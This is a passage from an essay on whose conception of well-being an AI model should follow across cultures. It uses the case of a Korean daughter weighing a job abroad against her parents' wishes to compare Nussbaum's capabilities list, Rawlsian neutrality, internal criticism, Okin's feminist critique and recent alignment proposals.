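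Sumner's requirement that her standards be her own is meant to deal with such cases. But then the assistant has to decide which of her wishes are really hers, and relying on her view was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. It could also apply the test unevenly, because people readily suspect that a dutiful daughter has absorbed her family's expectations but rarely suspect the same of an executive who wants to work eighty hours a week. It would be fairer to ask both the same question, such as whether they would still want this if their circumstances were easier.

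An assistant that defers to the user's view of well-being also takes a side. Aquinas and al-Ghazali held that people can be wrong about what is good for them, and an assistant that treats the user's standards as final rejects that position.

### A short list that cultures fill in differently

Another approach is to find a few goods that everyone needs and let each culture decide the rest. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has developed this idea furthest. Following Sen, she asks what people are actually able to do and to be, which she calls their capabilities. Her list has ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (forming a view of the good and planning one's life); affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks a just society secures at least a minimum level of all ten for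 every citizen.

Nussbaum allows for cultural differences in several ways. She words the items on her list abstractly so that each country can spell them out, and she accepts, for example, that a rule on free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. She also asks governments to make sure people are able to do the things on the list, without requiring them to do so. The Amish, a Christian group in America, believe it is wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote as long as voting is not compulsory. Finally, she offers the list for political purposes only, so that people can combine it with whatever they believe about the meaning of life.

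Critics doubt that Nussbaum's list is as independent of Western thought as she hopes. She replies that "ideas of activity and ability are everywhere", so the language of capabilities belongs to no one tradition. That may be true of the language, but the list includes choice in matters of reproduction and protection from discrimination over sexual orientation, which many religious conservatives reject. Johnson, in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities*, asks whether the approach is really comprehensive liberalism, a full liberal view of how to live, applied with tact. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, identifies three ways she selects capabilities: interpreting how people understand themselves, looking for features that any human life must have, and looking for what people with different beliefs could all accept. These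 need not produce the same list. For instance, many societies have understood themselves in terms of rank and obedience, which don't appear on hers.

Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, he thinks no list is complete because any list should stay open to revision. Nussbaum says the same of her own list, so they disagree mainly about who should write it. She reads him as wanting to leave that to democratic debate, and answers that some things, such as education for girls, are too important to depend on whether a tradition accepts them. Her position is coherent, but she is defending the list as correct rather than neutral.

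The list is most useful to an assistant when someone's basic capabilities are threatened. If the woman's parents had taken her passport, or her brother had hit her when she mentioned the job, an assistant guided by the list would not treat this as a cultural difference. It would also have a reason to tell her about options she didn't know she had, since Nussbaum (2014) argues that capabilities encourage people to hope and keep them from lowering their expectations. But the list doesn't settle whether she should go. She would use her capability for meaningful work by leaving and her capability for affiliation by staying, and Nussbaum wrote the list to guide constitutions, which can leave that choice to citizens.

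### Staying neutral

The American philosopher John Rawls faced a similar problem about the state. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how citizens who will never agree about God or the good life could live under the same laws. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons, without compromising their own beliefs. A Catholic might support freedom of religion because she thinks faith is worthless unless people come to it freely, and an atheist because he thinks no one should have to pretend to believe.

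An assistant could apply the same approach to its own conduct. Confucians, Muslims and secular liberals could each find reasons for an adviser to be honest, keep confidences, refuse to help with harm and leave the decision to the person who asked. These rules would govern how the assistant treats the woman while she decides whether to go abroad, without settling that choice for her.

Rawls accepted that a state can be neutral in its aims but not in its effects, a point Thomas Nagel had pressed in 1973 against Rawls's earlier work. Liberty and income help people with individual plans more than people whose idea of a good life needs a whole community to share it. An assistant that leaves decisions to the user has a similar effect. If a family makes those decisions together, one member's private conversation with the assistant already changes who decides. Researchers at the company Gloo make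 a related complaint, accusing models of "procedural secularism".

Defenders of neutrality can reply that every alternative is worse. An assistant that treated the decision as the family's would side with the family against any user who disagreed. An assistant can't be neutral about whether the user or her relatives should make the final decision, but it can offer to help her write to her parents or plan a conversation with them.

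An assistant also differs from a state because it is a company's product. Citizens of a democracy can vote to change the principles they live under, but an assistant's users have never agreed with one another on its rules, and the company can change them overnight.

### Reasoning from inside a tradition

An assistant might instead help people think further with ideas they already hold. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) that the best critics are connected ones, who appeal to values they share with the people they criticise. Nussbaum and Sen defended a similar kind of internal criticism in a 1989 essay on India, arguing that people can find within a culture the means to question its customs.

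If the woman says she wants to be a good daughter in the Confucian sense, the assistant could ask what that requires of her brother, and mention that in the *Analects* children may gently correct their parents. She can accept this reasoning without adopting anyone else's values, and it may lead her to question an unfair arrangement that an assistant would leave unchallenged if it only deferred to her. Similarly, South African judges who struck down a rule favouring male heirs also praised ubuntu.

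Traditions contain more than one view, however, and the assistant has to choose what to bring up. It could cite a passage in the *Book of Rites* that tells a woman to follow her father, but citing that or any other Confucian text would mean joining an argument among Confucians. A pastor or an aunt also has to choose, but she knows the family and will have to face them afterwards. Traditions also differ in how much they value reflection. Some religious people think trusting a teacher is wiser than weighing everything for oneself, so an assistant that invites them to think it over is already recommending a different way to live.

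### Many assistants with different outlooks

If no single outlook suits everyone, different organisations could offer different assistants. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Positive Alignment*. The paper's sixteen authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They argue that knowledge of what makes a life good is spread among many people and places, so any central attempt to define it ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They contrast their approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values".

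Under their proposal, a few developers would still build the general models, and others would add the values. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, or an online community could set up a council to decide how the assistants in its space behave, much as volunteer moderators run forums now. Groups that disliked the result could copy the system, change it and leave. Assistants of this kind already exist, such as Ansari for Muslims and Gloo's models for Christians. An openly Muslim assistant is also more honest than a general one with undeclared leanings.

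The danger of assistants that share their users' outlooks is that people will hear less from those who disagree with them. If an evangelical family and the secular family next door each consult such an assistant, each may find the other harder to understand. Laukkonen and colleagues foresee isolated systems and recommend shared technical standards so that different assistants can work together. Those standards would let the families' assistants arrange a meeting, but they wouldn't make either family more willing to listen.

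A second weakness is that the person who chooses an assistant may not be the one who uses it. In the homeschooling example, the parent buys the package and the child uses it. Only the person who controls the account can switch, so a market of assistants could give every community its own assistant while leaving some members with less say than they had with a general one. Small groups may also have nothing to choose from, because few companies will build an assistant for speakers of Khoekhoe.

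### When a daughter and her parents disagree

Suppose the woman wants to take the job, and her mother asks the same assistant how to persuade her to stay. If the assistant follows each user's own view, it helps both sides of the quarrel. If it follows Korean culture, it has to decide whose version of that culture to use, and the one in its training text may be closer to her mother's.

In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that respect for cultures often means respect for the men who speak for them. She thought anyone claiming rights for a group should at least have to consult its women, not only its elders. Her main example was a Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after forty years and five children. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. After protests that judges had no business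 interpreting Muslim law, parliament passed a law in 1986 to overturn the ruling. Indian courts have since restored much of the protection.

Drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman, Okin also argued that such rules matter even in marriages that never end, because the spouse who can leave more easily has more say. Likewise, if an assistant tells a daughter what she could earn, where she could live and what help her parents could get, she may have more influence at home even if she never leaves.

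Some political theorists give groups more latitude. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism is in tension with tolerating communities that may not respect women's interests. Elsewhere he has defended such toleration, provided that members are free to leave, though a daughter with no income and no other home has little freedom to do so.

Others object to how Okin framed the conflict. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), the Indian-born philosopher Uma Narayan rejected the idea that women who criticise their culture have picked up the habit from the West. She traced her feminism to her mother's unhappiness in the family home, which she saw long before she read any feminist theory. She also noticed that self-described defenders of tradition tend to complain of Westernisation when women's roles change, but not when men take up new clothes or machines.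 Bhabha, replying to Okin in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, likewise pointed out that liberalism is not simply foreign to formerly colonised peoples, and that disagreement over it is not simply between young and old.

An assistant that took Narayan seriously would treat the woman as one of the people who decide what being a Korean daughter means, and her mother as another. It would not tell the daughter that wanting the job is un-Korean, or that she has to choose between her culture and her freedom.

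Caution about culture can also go too far. In *Multiculturalism without Culture*, the political theorist Anne Phillips describes feminists who had become so anxious about cultural imperialism that they struggled to call any practice oppressive. Assistants that support custom more strongly in Asia than in the West may have a similar problem.

The assistant could help the mother explain how frightened she is of growing old alone, and could refuse to help her threaten to cut her daughter off. Parents who think they are entitled to insist would correctly see this as taking the daughter's side, because it assumes that the decision belongs to the daughter and that her mother may persuade but not coerce her.

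### What researchers and developers propose

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to support flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way", where polycentric means that many institutions share authority. They compare AI's current focus on preventing harm to psychology's long focus on illness. They describe four families of theories, which equate well-being with happiness, getting what one wants, a list of objective goods, or the exercise of virtue. They think a good assistant would draw on all four rather than choose among them, since virtue helps people reach worthwhile goals and reaching them brings satisfaction.

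The researchers answer the charge of imposition by appealing to consent. A user may authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, as someone might ask a friend to stop her from texting a former partner. The researchers oppose an assistant that sets those goals for her. But they don't claim to avoid taking sides. They name some values that recur across cultures, such as safety, relationships and agency, but concede that not everyone accepts even these. They say there can be no "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any approach to alignment less than ideal or even harmful. They also leave open when an assistant may resist what a user says she wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

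These concessions answer the easier criticisms, but two problems remain. First, the four theories support one another when life goes well but conflict when it is hard. Staying with her parents might make the woman more virtuous but less happy, and an assistant that draws on all four theories has no way to decide which matters more. Second, the word "authored" suits some people better than others. A woman who believes God gave her a purpose thinks she received it rather than authored it, and members of a family who plan their lives together share the authorship.

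OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, models should help people pursue what matters to them within boundaries that OpenAI sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The document also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, in a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. The daughter and her mother would be a difficult case. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the document, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

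OpenAI has also consulted the public. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no one person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and reports that more than 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI made the final decisions. It changed parts of the document where participants disagreed, but rejected some proposals as too risky, according to Laukkonen and colleagues.

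### What evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are partly factual. Researchers could test whether separate assistants harden divisions by randomly assigning people to an assistant based on their religion or to a general one, then measuring a year later how well each group understands its neighbours. They could ask people from many traditions whether they accept the same rules for an adviser, and why, to see how much overlap there is to build on. They could also learn which preferences are adaptive by following people whose options improve, such as daughters whose parents start to receive paid care.

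The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* announces a three-year, $3.6 million project on designing AI for long-term well-being instead of short-term satisfaction. Louis Tay, who studied basic needs with Ed Diener, is one of the project's leaders. Research on self-determination theory has made progress on a related factual question, whether people do better when they endorse their reasons for acting.

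Other disputes would remain however much data we had. A perfect trial might find that women whose assistants encouraged independence earned more, saw their parents less and were as satisfied after five years as women whose assistants encouraged family duty. Someone who equates well-being with satisfaction would judge the two outcomes equally good. Nussbaum might look at what each group was now able to do, and a Confucian might ask how the parents were. If some women changed their minds once care was available, the trial still couldn't show that their earlier wish to stay had been false, since people can have good reasons for wanting different things in different circumstances. No trial could show how much a mother's loneliness should count against her daughter's career.
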